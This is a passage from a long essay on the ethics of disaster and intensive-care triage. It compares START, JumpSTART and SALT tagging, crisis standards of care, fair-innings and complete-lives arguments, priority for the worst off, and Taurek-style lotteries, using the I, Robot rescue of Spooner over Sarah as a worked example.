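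The other changes also follow from how children's bodies and minds work. The normal range for breathing is 15 to 45 breaths a minute. Responders check whether a child is alert or reacts properly to a voice or to pain, rather than whether the child obeys commands, because a toddler may be too young to understand them. A child with a red tag has no priority over an adult with one. Illinois EMSC recommends a standard system for children partly because emotions might otherwise influence decisions about who lives and dies.

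SALT uses the same categories for adults and children but keeps the exception, with two breaths instead of five. Lerner and colleagues explain that two is easier to remember, takes less time and matches the American Heart Association's resuscitation guidelines. Again, none of these reasons is about how much a child's life is worth.

A teenager's treatment can depend on how old they look, because the advice is to use JumpSTART for a victim who appears to be a child and START for one who appears to be a young adult. Two 14-year-olds who both have a pulse but are not breathing could therefore get different treatment if one is taller and looks like an adult.

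JumpSTART is probably the most widely used triage system for children in the United States, but scientific review of it has been limited, according to *JumpSTART Pediatric Triage Algorithm*, an archived US government page. In a South African study of 3,461 injured children, which Lerner and colleagues describe, JumpSTART identified only 3.2 percent of those with severe injuries. The test may have been too harsh, because the researchers defined "severe" by a standard injury score, and a child can have a bad injury without needing help in the next few minutes. Even so, it is hard to trust JumpSTART to determine who can wait when it missed nearly all the severely injured children in the study.

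### From sickest first to likeliest to benefit first

Emergency departments also sort patients on ordinary days, and they start with the sickest. In the Emergency Severity Index, a common method, the nurse first asks, in effect, "is the patient dying?", according to StatPearls, a medical reference work. If so, that patient goes first. Waiting does the others relatively little harm, because staff will get to them too.

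The *Statement on Medical Ethics during Public Health Emergencies* (2023), from the World Medical Association, an international body of doctors, ordinarily gives priority to the people with the greatest health need, provided that treatment can benefit them. It accepts that triage may be necessary when needs overwhelm resources. In extreme conditions, it permits doctors to leave some people untreated because others are more likely to benefit, or because more people can be saved that way.

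American planners call the emergency version "crisis standards of care." Echenique and colleagues quote guidance on nuclear explosions that describes a move from treating the "sickest first" to treating those "most likely to survive" first. Scarcity triggers the change. Under SALT, for instance, responders need the gray tag only when there isn't enough help at the scene. Neither SALT nor the WMA's statement sets a numerical threshold for the shortage, so two hospitals in the same city could switch at different times.

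A numerical threshold for a crisis would have its own problem, because the planner's choice of rule affects whether the threshold is met. Suppose the ventilator that doubles a patient's chance of survival could go to either of two patients, whose chances without it are 20 and 40 percent. In a crisis, the planner maximizes the average chance, so the healthier patient gets the ventilator and the two end up at 20 and 80 percent, an average of 50. In normal times, the planner favors whoever is worst off, so the sicker patient gets it and both end up at 40 percent. If a crisis is any result below 45 percent, each rule leads to a result that calls for the other, since the crisis rule yields 50 percent, which is not a crisis, and the normal rule yields 40 percent, which is.

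Echenique and colleagues avoid this circle by making the change gradual. The better the overall result, the more weight the worst-off person gets, and the weight has to match the result it produces. In their simplest version, the score v of a plan is the number that satisfies

v = (1 − v) × average chance + v × lowest chance.

Giving the ventilator to the sicker patient scores 0.40, and giving it to the healthier one scores about 0.38, so the sicker patient gets it. If both patients are in worse shape, starting at 10 and 20 percent, the scores are 0.20 and about 0.22, so the healthier patient gets it.

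Their model also gives a reason for the switch. When there are too few ventilators for all the sickest patients, some of them will go without whatever the planner does, so putting the sickest first lowers the average chance of survival without raising the lowest. This is a good argument if all that matters about the worst-off is the lowest chance any of them has. It is weaker if a gain to any very sick patient counts for more than the same gain to a healthier one, because then each sick patient who gets a ventilator counts in favor of putting the sickest first.

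Hard times may make people care more about the vulnerable rather than less. Echenique and colleagues model both attitudes. As an example of greater concern, they point to governments that have responded to crises by moving education money towards programs that favor vulnerable students.

### Intensive care in the pandemic

Field triage takes a minute, but a patient may need a ventilator for weeks. Several health systems wrote rules for allocating ventilators before Covid-19, and others did so hurriedly in early 2020, but the rules did not all use the same criteria.

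The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law issued its 2015 guideline to prepare for an influenza pandemic. Its main goal, as Echenique and colleagues quote it, is to save the most lives by giving priority to patients "for whom ventilator therapy would most likely be lifesaving." Taken literally, that phrase describes survival gain, or how much a ventilator raises a patient's chance of survival, but this is easily confused with the chance of survival itself. Echenique and colleagues also cite a 2008 description of clinical guidelines that would take ventilators away from the patients most likely to die and give them to those most likely to live, some of whom may barely need them.

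Italian guidance from 2020 reserved scarce resources for patients with a much greater probability of survival and a longer life expectancy, to produce the most benefit for the largest number of people. This indirectly favors younger patients, who usually have more years left.

In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence issued a guideline on critical care for adults on March 20, 2020. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the only specific factor it mentioned was frailty. A draft national guideline later that month used a score that combined age, frailty and other illnesses. Health officials apparently rejected it, and the National Health Service published no official rule in its place. British intensive care units did not run out of capacity in the first wave, so doctors did not have to ration openly.

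The British draft counted age directly, but age can stand for three different things. Older patients were more likely to die of Covid-19, they usually have fewer years left, and they have already had more of a normal life. Frailty is also ambiguous because it may affect a patient's chance of survival, length of life or quality of life. Someone who wants only to save the most lives can accept age or frailty as a predictor of survival, but would have to object to counting either one again once the prediction includes it.

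Maryland asked the public about triage at community forums between 2012 and 2014, before it needed a rule. People supported saving the most lives and the most life-years, but they worried about taking treatment away from a patient who had already started it. The state's Covid-19 guidance drew on those discussions. A rule that allows doctors to withdraw ventilators should save more people than one that doesn't, because doctors can move a ventilator from a patient who arrived early and is doing badly to someone more likely to survive. But using that rule means removing a machine that is keeping someone alive, which responders who sort casualties with colored tags never have to do.

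### Great need and a poor prognosis

For almost 30 years, the World Medical Association's *Statement on Medical Ethics in the Event of Disasters* (1994) was the clearest international text on disaster triage. It told doctors to treat patients in the order that would save the most lives and minimize illness and injury. Passing by a badly injured person for this reason did not count as failing to help someone in mortal danger. Doctors could consider only a patient's medical condition and likely response to treatment. They also had to show compassion to the people they passed by, for example by giving them pain relief and, if possible, finding someone to stay with them.

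The WMA rescinded that statement in October 2023, at the same meeting where it adopted its statement on public health emergencies. The WMA's *Declaration of Montevideo* (2011), which covers disaster preparedness, refers to the 2023 statement in its October 2026 revision and has no triage rule of its own. The 2023 statement is worded more as a permission than a command, since it says triage "can involve" leaving people untreated. It still requires decisions to rest mainly on factors that doctors have determined and that relate directly to a person's health. Under that rule, a doctor could probably use age to predict survival, but not to give a child priority for having lived fewer years.

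*Our Fundamental Principles*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says that the principle of impartiality requires the movement to help people according to their needs alone and to put "the most urgent cases of distress" first. Pictet's *The Fundamental Principles of the Red Cross*, a commentary on the 1965 version of the principles, identifies two ideas in impartiality. Non-discrimination rules out favoring people for their nationality, race, religion, class or politics, and proportionality ties the amount and order of help to the degree of need.

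Doctors and humanitarians agree on the first idea but can disagree on the second. Suppose one surgical team has two casualties. Nadia is unresponsive with no pulse at the wrist, and surgery would raise her chance of survival from zero to 5 percent. Tomas is awake but breathing 36 times a minute, and surgery would raise his chance from 30 percent to 70 percent.

| Rule | Who comes first |
|---|---|
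| START | Neither, since both have red tags |
| SALT | Tomas, if the responder judges that Nadia is unlikely to survive with the help available |
| WMA 2023, ordinary conditions | Nadia, if a 5 percent chance counts as being able to benefit |
| WMA 2023, extreme conditions | Tomas |
| Red Cross impartiality, taken literally | Nadia |

The law of war doesn't settle the choice between Nadia and Tomas either. According to the ICRC's casebook, only medical reasons can justify treating one wounded person before another, and Nadia's urgency and Tomas's better prognosis are both medical reasons.

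Someone who accepts impartiality can narrow the gap by asking what a person needs help for. A man whom no surgeon can save needs morphine and company rather than surgery, and he should get them first because his distress is the most urgent. The WMA recommended much the same care in its old statement. But this doesn't narrow the gap in Nadia's case. Surgery would save one in 20 people in her condition, so she does need it, and more urgently than Tomas does. A team that operates on Tomas first can expect to save more lives, but it can't also claim to have put the most urgent case first.

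## Can being a child, or being worst off, outweigh a better chance of survival?

Neither JumpSTART nor SALT puts a red-tagged child ahead of a red-tagged adult. Anyone who thinks the robot in *I, Robot* should have gone to Sarah therefore needs a reason that these triage systems leave out. People have offered several, and some turn out to support Spooner.

### Reasons for saving the child

A child usually has more years to gain. *Healthcare Priorities* (2023) calls this the efficiency justification for using age, because it favors the young only as far as treating them does more good.

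The fair innings view favors a child because the child has lived less so far. Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, gave 70 years as an example of a normal span and described anyone who lives longer as "living on borrowed time." The view concerns a person's whole life, not their state at the moment of rescue. Williams thought age at death was only a first approximation of whether someone had a fair innings, because the quality of the years matters too. He concluded that fairness between generations would require more discrimination against older people than efficiency alone would.

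*Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) discusses a case that separates two reasons for favouring the young, that they have more years to gain and that they have lived fewer. One dose of a drug would give either of two patients, aged 20 and 70, ten more years of life. Someone who counts only life-years has no preference, but someone who believes in fair innings gives the dose to the 20-year-old.

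However, fair innings gives Sarah priority over Spooner only in its graded version, in which a person's claim to go on living gets weaker with every year lived. Savulescu (2025) explains in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* that the philosopher John Harris instead set a threshold of about 70. Everyone below it has an equal claim, so on his version Sarah has no priority.

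Another reason to put children first is that they depend on adults, who owe them protection. This matters a great deal for a parent, a teacher or a lifeguard at a children's pool, who has taken responsibility for particular children. It matters less for a stranger or a passing robot, unless someone has given the robot the job of protecting them. Giving children extra priority because they are dependent can also count their dependence twice. If a child is too weak to open a car door, her chance of surviving without help is lower, and her survival gain already reflects that. Adults may well have a duty to give up their places to children, but it doesn't follow that a rescuer may make that choice for them.

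Finally, many people expect children to come first, and surveys often find support for this. In *Access to novel drugs and therapeutics for children and youth* (2023), members of citizens' panels gave reasons that included fair innings and children's future potential. If people expect priority for children because they think it fair, the expectation adds little to the argument from fairness. It could still matter in practice, since parents might not trust a rescue service they believed would leave their children behind.

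### The complete lives system

The bioethicists Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) made the best-known proposal for giving priority to the young in medicine. Their paper, *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, sets out a "complete lives system" for allocating resources such as donor organs and vaccines. It combines priority for the youngest with prognosis, saving the most lives, and lotteries. In public health emergencies, it also gives some priority to people whose work saves others.

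Under the system, priority rises through childhood, is highest between about 15 and 40, and then falls. Persad and colleagues think it is worse for a 20-year-old woman to die than a two-month-old girl, even though the baby has had less life, because the woman has a developed personality and unfinished plans, and other people have put years of care and education into her. They count only the investment that a person of a given age is morally entitled to have received, so a poor adolescent has the same priority as a wealthy one.

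Savulescu describes similar arguments from other philosophers. Peter Singer compares life to climbing a Himalayan mountain, where the worst time to give up is just before the summit. Ronald Dworkin argues that death is worse when it comes after someone has invested heavily in a life but before that investment has produced results. Savulescu thinks these arguments would put the greatest value on the lives of people in their 30s or 40s.

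This counts against Sarah, who at 12 is just below the ages with the highest priority. Spooner is within that range if he is in his late thirties. The system also takes prognosis into account, because its purpose is to let people live complete lives. If rescue would give either of them a normal lifespan, prognosis favors Spooner too.

In *Standing By Our Principles*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010) defend the system against two philosophers, Kerstein and Bognar, and apply it to their test cases. In one, the choice is between an infant who could live to 80 and a 20-year-old who could live five more years. Persad and colleagues put the infant first because five years would not let the 20-year-old carry out her plans. In another, the choice is between a 20-year-old who could gain four years and two 55-year-olds who could gain two years each. They favor the 20-year-old but think a lottery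 might also be acceptable, because nobody would get a complete life either way.

The obvious objection is that the system discriminates against older people. Persad and colleagues reply that age is unlike sex or race because everyone passes through different ages. A 65-year-old who loses out to a 25-year-old was once 25 too. They argue that treating her differently because she has already had more years is not ageist, though treating her worse because of a stereotype about old people would be. They also reject the objection that age, like income, is not a medical matter, arguing that a long life is one of the outcomes medicine aims for.

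Their reply works best if the rule has been in force for a lifetime, because someone who is 65 when a hospital adopts it had no such priority at 25. The reply also fails to justify putting young adults ahead of small children, since an infant whom doctors pass over for a 20-year-old will never reach 20, as the 65-year-old did.

Using age only to predict survival is separate from giving children priority, and age in years can be a rough guide. *Age and grit in prioritising intensive care* (2025) reports that patients' age in years was only moderately related to their biological age, yet age in years was the only factor significantly associated with not getting an intensive care bed.

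### How much would Sarah's youth have to count?

Persad and colleagues call their system a framework, not an algorithm, and it lacks the fixed weights a rescue robot would need. Kerstein and Bognar suggested a formula for balancing life-years against lives, but Persad and colleagues showed that it would save 80 people for a week each instead of two people for 30 years each. The two people would gain 37.5 times as many life-years in total, but the formula favors the larger group because it has 40 times as many people.

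The film case is easier, as there is only one person on each side. Suppose Sarah, at 12, has 70 years left and Spooner, at 37, has 45, so that either would live to 82. These ages and lifespans are only illustrative. The expected life-years are:

- Spooner: 0.45 × 45 = 20.25
- Sarah: 0.11 × 70 = 7.7

A robot that counted life-years would therefore not go to her. With 70 years to gain, she would need about a 29 percent chance of survival (20.25 ÷ 70) to tie. If her chance were 35 percent, the robot would go to her without giving any extra weight to youth.

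If her chance of survival is 11 percent, each of her years would have to count about 2.6 times as much as each of his (20.25 ÷ 7.7). If the robot counts lives instead of years, her life would have to count about 4.1 times as much as his (0.45 ÷ 0.11). As a policy, that means accepting the deaths of about four adults for every child saved.

*Is Public Health Environmentally Sustainable?* (2025) reports that, on standard interpretations, all the common principles of fair distribution favor younger people when other things are equal. But other things are far from equal here, and a preference for the young could be quite strong without reaching a weight of 4.1. If the strength of a claim were inversely proportional to years lived, for example, Sarah's claim would be 37 ÷ 12, or about 3.1, times as strong as Spooner's.

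The figure of 2.6 also understates what a believer in fair innings must accept. On this view, years after 37 count the same for both people, because each would have lived equally long by then. All of Sarah's advantage therefore has to come from the 25 years between 12 and 37. Each of those years would have to count about 5.6 times as much as a later one for her claim to equal the other person's.

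Adler and colleagues give a more exact way to do this. They use a function g that rises more and more slowly as a life gets longer, so that adding a year to a short life counts for more than adding one to a long life. If both people would otherwise die now, and all years are equally good, the value of a rescue is

chance of survival × [g(length of life if saved) − g(length of life so far)].

This weighs the lifetimes that people might actually have. The other method that they consider weighs expected lifetimes. It first works out how long each person can expect to live on average, and only then applies g:

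g(life so far + chance of survival × years to gain) − g(life so far).

The two methods can disagree about Sarah and Spooner.

| What happens to the value of an extra year when life so far doubles | g(x) | A year at 12 compared with a year at 37 | Weighing actual lifetimes | Weighing expected lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | x | Equal | Spooner | Spooner |
| Falls by about 30 percent | √x | 1.8 times | Spooner | Spooner |
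| Halves | ln x | 3.1 times | Spooner | Sarah |
| Falls to a quarter | −1/x | 9.5 times | Sarah | Sarah |

In the third row, weighing actual lifetimes gives Spooner 0.45 × ln(82/37), or about 0.36, and Sarah 0.11 × ln(82/12), or about 0.21. Weighing expected lifetimes gives Spooner ln(57.25/37), or about 0.44, and Sarah ln(19.7/12), or about 0.50.

Adler and colleagues point out that each method has a technical flaw that the other avoids. A planner who weighs actual lifetimes can end up rejecting a policy that gives everyone better prospects, while one who weighs expected lifetimes can end up rejecting a policy with better odds of a good overall result. Weighing expected lifetimes seems harder to defend in the film's case. It treats Sarah's 11 percent chance of survival as 7.7 certain years added to a very short life, where extra years get the most weight, although she will either die at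 12 or live to about 82.

Another common argument for favoring the young is that a prudent person planning a whole life would want help early, to have a better chance of reaching old age. On these figures, this argument also supports saving Spooner. Someone who was equally likely to have such an accident at 12 or at 37, and could arrange to be rescued at only one of those ages, would expect to gain more years by choosing 37.

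### Who is worst off?

People who want the worst-off to come first often disagree about who the worst-off are. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* (2023) takes the worst-off to be the patients at greatest risk of dying without treatment. Persad and colleagues distinguish between people who lack something valuable now and people who have lacked it over their whole lives. Others might define the worst-off as those whom treatment is least likely to save, or those whom society has treated worst.

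Five invented patients need the same machine.

| Patient | Age | Chance without it | Chance with it | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 60 | 2% | 25% | Comfortable |
| Walter | 45 | 10% | 15% | Comfortable |
| Kit | 9 | 30% | 60% | Comfortable |
| Dana | 50 | 40% | 70% | Homeless for most of adult life |
| Omar | 40 | 20% | 80% | Comfortable |

Vera is the sickest now, Walter is the least likely to survive with treatment, Kit has had the shortest life and Dana is the most disadvantaged. Maximizing survival means choosing Omar, who is not the worst off in any of these ways.

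Treating the sickest first makes sense when the others can get help later. But Persad and colleagues argue against it when the resource is always scarce, as donor livers are. If a liver goes to a patient who has suddenly become very ill, another patient whose disease is progressing slowly may be just as ill next year, when there may be no liver. Persad and colleagues consider it morally arbitrary how sick people happen to be on the day a liver arrives. They also report that some American transplant centers misrepresented patients' health to get organs, which the rule gives people a reason to do.

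Kerstein and Bognar objected that doctors who reject this rule would be ignoring the greatest medical need. Persad and colleagues answered that, when not everyone can be treated, the people in greatest need are those who have not had a complete life and can benefit substantially. They accused their critics of assuming that the sickest are the neediest. The accusation seems right, but they also define need in a way that assumes their own conclusion.

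Walter has the weakest case. His chance of survival with treatment is only 15 percent because the machine does little for him, so giving priority to those with the lowest chance with treatment would send help where it was least useful.

Dana's claim is harder to assess. Under Adler and colleagues' approach, past poverty strengthens her claim because her life has gone worse so far, but continuing poverty can weaken it because the years that treatment would give her may also be hard. Persad and colleagues think priority for the young has an appeal that priority for the poor or for minorities lacks, since everyone ages. Someone could reply that Dana's disadvantage is worse precisely because most people never share it. In practice, a rescuer can often guess a person's age at a glance but can't see a history of homelessness, and asking about it would be slow and intrusive.

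In the film, the sickest-first rule gives no reason to choose between the two, because both would certainly drown without help. Sarah's lower chance of survival if rescued is the same kind of claim as Walter's, so her shorter life is the better reason to call her worse off.

### Priority for the person likelier to die

Survival chances can also matter when the same help would benefit two people equally but they start with different chances. In an example from the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson's *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances*, Ahmed has a 50 percent chance of surviving the next year and Bogart has about 67 percent. They are alike in every other relevant respect, and a planner can raise either one's chance by 10 percentage points. The expected number of deaths is the same either way, but Stefánsson argues that Ahmed should get the help because Bogart is already more likely to live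 and so has a weaker claim.

The principle takes its name from a similar one in economics, which favors giving a fixed benefit to whoever is worse off. The principle for chances applies only when the two increases are equal. In *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, Stefánsson defends the broader view that an extra percentage point of survival chance usually matters less the higher a person's chance already is. This supports rescuing one trapped miner, who would otherwise die, over safety improvements that would give each of 100 other miners slightly less than one extra percentage point. The expected number of lives saved is the same, but the trapped miner starts with no chance of survival. Philosophers disagree about such cases, and Stefánsson allows that the last few points might matter more again when they make survival certain.

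The main objection comes from state dominance, the principle that one plan is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. Suppose two patients need a kidney and only one is available. One patient dies whether a doctor tosses a coin or simply chooses who gets it, so state dominance implies that the two plans are equally good. Stefánsson prefers the coin toss because it raises the lower of the two patients' chances of survival.

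Stefánsson answers with a case about Ann, who likes risks, and Bell, who dislikes them. One will get a safe life and the other a gamble between a better life and a worse one. Both women want Ann to have the gamble. But whoever gets it, the possible outcomes are the same except for which woman is in which position, so a planner who accepts state dominance and cares equally about everyone must be indifferent between the two assignments. He thinks the planner should respect what both women want. This is a good reason to doubt state dominance, although it doesn't show that people with low chances deserve priority.

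Even if an extra chance of survival matters less the higher a person's chance already is, that doesn't favor rescuing Sarah. Let v(p) be the moral value of someone having a survival chance of p, where a higher chance is always better. If the robot goes to Spooner, the total is v(0.45) + v(0). If it goes to Sarah, the total is v(0) + v(0.11). The first total is larger however quickly the value diminishes, because both people start at zero and the robot can raise Spooner's chance further. Sarah's 11 percent is her chance if the robot rescues her, so it doesn't show that she was worse off than Spooner beforehand.

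Priority would matter if Spooner had some chance of getting out alone, say 30 percent. Rescue would then add 15 points to his chance and 11 to Sarah's, so survival maximization would still choose him. If the value of a chance is its square root, going to Spooner has a total value of about 0.67 and going to Sarah about 0.88. The robot would go to her, and about four more people would die in every 100 such accidents than if it went to him.

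### Less priority when things get worse

How much priority the worst-off get could also depend on how bad the situation is. Echenique and colleagues base their formula on this idea, scoring a plan by combining the average chance of survival with the lowest. They argue that inequality is acceptable for the sake of survival in hard times but not in times of plenty (posted January 2026, revised July 2026).

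The effect is easiest to see with many patients. Suppose 100 people need ventilators and only 60 are available, and take the chances of survival from the model's own illustration. Weak patients have a 10 percent chance without a ventilator and 20 percent with one, and strong patients have 50 percent without one and 100 percent with one.

| Weak patients | Expected survivors, weak first | Expected survivors, strong first | Plan with the higher score |
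|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 76 | Weak first |
| 30 | 56 | 68 | Strong first |

The tipping point is 20 weak patients. With only ten, the planner accepts four fewer expected survivors to raise every weak patient's chance from 10 to 20 percent. With 30, doing so would mean 12 fewer expected survivors, and the planner switches. With only 20 ventilators, the tipping point would fall to 15.

The exact numbers depend on how quickly priority for the worst-off grows with welfare, a rate that Echenique and colleagues chose for convenience in this example. Their general result describes a family of rules. It can justify giving less priority in a crisis, but it doesn't determine how much less a hospital should give.

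In 2005, floods after Hurricane Katrina cut off Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans, and the power failed. Staff first evacuated patients who could walk, then those who needed help, and then the critically ill. The staff reasoned that the sickest, many of whom had asked not to be resuscitated, had the "least to lose." Echenique and colleagues cite this as a switch to saving the most people. It is less clear that this order did save the most people, because patients who can walk may also be the best able to wait. Evacuating them first saves more lives only if they are in danger too, or if moving them is so quick that many more people get out.

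Their opposite version gives vulnerable people more priority in hard times. It could suit the start of a pandemic, when few people are immune and a government might vaccinate the most vulnerable first. Neither version would help Sarah in the film, because the lowest chance of survival is zero whomever the robot leaves behind, and the average chance is higher if it saves Spooner.

### What priority can cost

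A standard objection to helping the worst-off first is that it could use up almost all the available resources for very little benefit. A team that followed it as an absolute rule would spend a whole night raising one dying patient's chance of survival from 1 percent to 2 percent, even if ten others each missed a 50-percentage-point increase in theirs. Persad and colleagues raise this objection to treating the sickest first, and they include prognosis in their own system partly so that young people with very poor prospects don't receive a disproportionate share of resources. When the worst-off can gain only slightly and others could gain a lot, they think helping the others is often justified.

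Most defenders of priority can accept this, because they want a benefit to the worst-off to count for more without outweighing every benefit to others. If it counts five times as much, the dying patient's one point is worth five, which is still far less than the other ten patients' 500 points.

But a weight only limits the loss from each decision, and those losses can add up. With the same weight of five, a rescuer who could add either 11 points to a worst-off person's chance or 50 points to someone else's would choose the worst-off person every time, since 11 times five is 55. Over 1,000 such choices, the rescuer would save about 110 people instead of 500. A smaller weight reduces the loss, but the principle of priority doesn't determine which weight is right. Persad and colleagues quote the economist Amartya Sen, who accepted that justice requires giving the deprived person more without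 specifying how much more.

One partial solution is to ignore very small benefits. Persad and colleagues suggest that a few extra weeks of life may not matter when someone else could gain many years. That would rule out a patient who can only be kept alive until next month, but not Sarah, who has a small chance of a very large benefit. A rescuer who instead set a minimum chance of survival would have to explain why Sarah's 11 percent is too low.

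## Is it fairer to refuse to rank lives and draw lots?

With a lottery, the rescuer would not have to give that explanation. Nor would the rescuer have to set a minimum chance of survival or decide how much weight to give youth, and everyone in the draw would have some chance of rescue. Most philosophers who write about such lotteries start from an argument by John Taurek, which concerned a simpler choice than the one in *I, Robot*.

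### David and the five others

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagines owning a small supply of a life-saving drug. Six strangers will die without it. One, David, needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people would say the five should get the drug. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six a 50 percent chance of living.

His main reason is that losses to different people do not add up to a larger loss that anyone suffers. If the five die, each of them loses a life, and none of them loses more than David would. Taurek has David answer the claim that five deaths are worse than one by asking, "Worse for whom?" If Taurek could carry either five equally valuable objects or one out of a fire, he would take the five, because together they are worth more to him. But with people, he is moved by what each person stands to lose, so he would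 still toss the coin if there were fifty people on the other side.

Taurek also argues that if David owned the drug, he would do nothing wrong by taking it himself. He infers that another owner would do nothing wrong by giving it to David, and so has no duty to save the five. Many people also think that someone may keep their own arm rather than lose it to save a stranger's life. By the same reasoning, Taurek accepts that a bystander may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die.

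Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, argues that David's being allowed to save himself does not show that a bystander may save him instead of the five. David may save himself because he would otherwise die, but a bystander loses nothing by saving the five.

Parfit uses headaches to defend adding up different people's losses. A person can sensibly judge that fifty mild headaches over a lifetime would be worse than one migraine, even though they would never feel all fifty at once. Parfit thinks the total means the same thing when fifty people have one headache each. He also denies that saving the larger group shows unequal concern: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

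The headache example shows that adding up suffering across people makes sense, but not that the sum has to matter morally. Taurek could accept the first claim and deny the second. But apart from Taurek and the writer C. S. Lewis, Parfit could think of nobody who held that a million people's suffering is no worse than one person's.

### When the rescuer works for the public

Taurek makes an exception that matters for rescue machines. In his example, a volcano erupts on an island with many people at the north end and a handful at the south. A coast guard captain has the only ship and is halfway between them. Taurek allows that the captain may have a duty to sail north without tossing a coin.

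Taurek's explanation is that the ship belongs to all the islanders. Before the eruption, they could have agreed to use it to save as many people as possible, since none of them knew where they would be and this policy gave each of them the best chance. This is close to the argument from the veil of ignorance, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that many deaths are worse than a few. If a rescue robot belongs to a fire service or a coast guard, Taurek's paper supports a coin toss less strongly than its reputation suggests.

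The agreement breaks down if people know in advance where they will be. If most of the islanders live in the north, the southerners would be paying for a ship that will always go to their neighbors first. Taurek compares asking them to accept this with asking workers with IQs below 100 to give priority to people with IQs above 120. The woman with cystic fibrosis who expects to lose every contest for a ventilator is in much the same position as the southerners.

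Parfit agrees that it would be unfair to charge David for a rescue service that would always save the five before him. But he thinks this is a reason for the five to pay David's share, not for the rescuer to toss a coin. Suppose David stands to lose only his umbrella. It would still be unfair to charge him for a service that never protects it, but nobody would toss a coin between an umbrella and five lives. Having the five pay David's share makes the charge fair, but it does little for David if he dies.

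### Giving weight to both numbers and chances

Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, thinks Taurek's arguments against adding up losses fail, but he accepts part of the case for tossing a coin. In his view, saving more people and giving each person a chance are both good, so the rescuer has to weigh them against each other.

Lawlor's evidence is that many people hesitate between saving one life and saving two, but nobody hesitates between one and a million. If only numbers mattered, or only equal chances, both choices should be equally easy. Lawlor then considers a group of 1,000,000 and a group of 1,000,001. Tossing a coin here saves, on average, half a life fewer than choosing the larger group, as it does with one against two. But it gives a chance of rescue to a million people who would otherwise have none, rather than to just one person. He is inclined to toss the coin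 in this case.

Hesitation is fairly weak evidence, because a choice can be painful even when the right answer is clear. Still, Parfit is closer to Lawlor than his slogan suggests. In a footnote, he grants that there is some reason to toss a coin between David and the five, but says that the five lives outweigh it. He adds that David is unlucky to be the one who needs the whole supply, and that a coin toss could only pass that bad luck to someone else.

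### When one person is likelier to live

Taurek assumed the drug was certain to work. The robot in the film may fail to save whichever person it goes to, so "an equal chance" could mean an equal chance that the robot comes or an equal chance of living. A coin toss equalizes only the chance that the robot comes. Spooner's chance of living is then half of 45 percent, or 22.5 percent, and Sarah's is half of 11 percent, or 5.5 percent.

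To equalize their chances of living, the robot would have to favor Sarah. If x is the probability that it goes to her, the two chances are equal when

0.11x = 0.45(1 − x),

so x is 0.45 ÷ 0.56, or about 80 percent. Each of them then has about a 9 percent chance of living. Bradley attributes to Taurek a principle that leads to this lottery, which is to give each person the greatest chance of survival that everyone else can have too.

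A lottery weighted by prognosis reverses those odds. It gives each person a chance of being picked in proportion to their chance of survival if rescued, so the robot goes to Spooner about 80 percent of the time.

| Rule | Robot goes to Spooner | Spooner lives | Sarah lives | Expected lives saved | What the rule treats as equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the better prognosis | 100% | 45% | 0% | 0.45 | The value of a percentage point of survival, whoever gets it |
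| Lottery weighted by prognosis | 80% | 36% | 2% | 0.38 | The share of the draw for each point of prognosis |
| Coin toss | 50% | 22.5% | 5.5% | 0.28 | The chance of a rescue attempt |
| Equalizing lottery | 20% | 9% | 9% | 0.18 | The chance of living |

The lottery weighted by prognosis counts prognosis twice, because Sarah is less likely to win the draw and also less likely to live if she wins it. Spooner's prognosis is about 4 times as good as hers, but his chance of living under this lottery is about 17 times hers. A coin toss would keep each person's chance of living in proportion to their prognosis, giving Spooner 22.5 percent and Sarah 5.5 percent.

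The philosopher Katharina Berndt Rasmussen examines how unequal odds of rescue affect the case for lotteries. In her example, a sailor can head for either people stranded on rock A or people stranded on rock B. The sailor will certainly reach B, but an unpredictable current gives the boat only a 50 percent chance of reaching A. A coin toss therefore gives the people on A a 25 percent chance of living and the people on B a 50 percent chance. If fairness requires equal chances of living, the sailor must use a lottery that picks A with a probability of two-thirds, which gives everyone a one-in-three chance of living.

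If the current gets stronger, the sailor is less likely to reach A, so the lottery must send the boat there more often. Rasmussen calls this the awkward conclusion, and it is just as awkward in the film. If Sarah's chance of survival fell from 11 percent to 1 percent, the robot would have to go to her about 98 percent of the time, and Spooner's chance of survival would fall from 9 percent to 1 percent. If her chance fell to zero, there would be no point in going to her, so the robot would go to Spooner and his chance would rise to 45 percent.

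A defender of equal chances could accept all this for the sake of fairness. That is less foolish than it looks, because the equalizing lottery does raise the lower chance. Lawlor considers a rescuer who has a 10 percent chance of saving Smith and a 20 percent chance of saving Jones, and who could make the odds equal by tying bricks to his feet before swimming to Jones. If he did that and tossed a coin, each man would have a 5 percent chance. The equalizing lottery needs no bricks and gives each man almost 7 percent, by sending the rescuer to Smith two-thirds of the time. Even so, the loss is large, because compared with a coin toss, equalizing lowers Spooner's chance by nearly 14 percentage points to raise Sarah's by just over 3.

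Another defense is that people have an equal claim to the rescuer's effort, not to survival. The rescuer can then toss a coin whatever the odds are, and Lawlor thinks that Taurek's reasoning commits him to this. Lawlor's test cases show that the strength of this defense depends on how much the two people's prognoses differ.

| Smith's chance if chosen | Jones's chance if chosen | What a coin toss gives Smith | Extra deaths in 10,000 rescues, compared with always choosing Jones |
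|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 20% | 9.95 points | 5 |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 0.005 points | 4,999 |

When Smith's and Jones's odds of survival are nearly equal, tossing a coin gives Smith a real chance and barely lowers the expected number of survivors. When the odds are very unequal, Jones is left to die half the time, while Smith gains almost no chance of survival. The case in the film falls somewhere between these. A rule of always tossing a coin treats all these cases alike, whereas Lawlor's view can distinguish them, but he doesn't say how many lives it is worth losing to give Smith or Sarah a chance.

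Rasmussen's own rule never adds up different people's claims. It picks the policy that would give each person the greatest equal chance of living, before anyone knows which rock they will be on. In practice, a sailor who follows it makes the same choices as one who maximizes expected value. The rule extends Taurek's reasoning about the captain from numbers to odds, and it has the same gap when people know their place in advance.

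### Lotteries that favor the larger group

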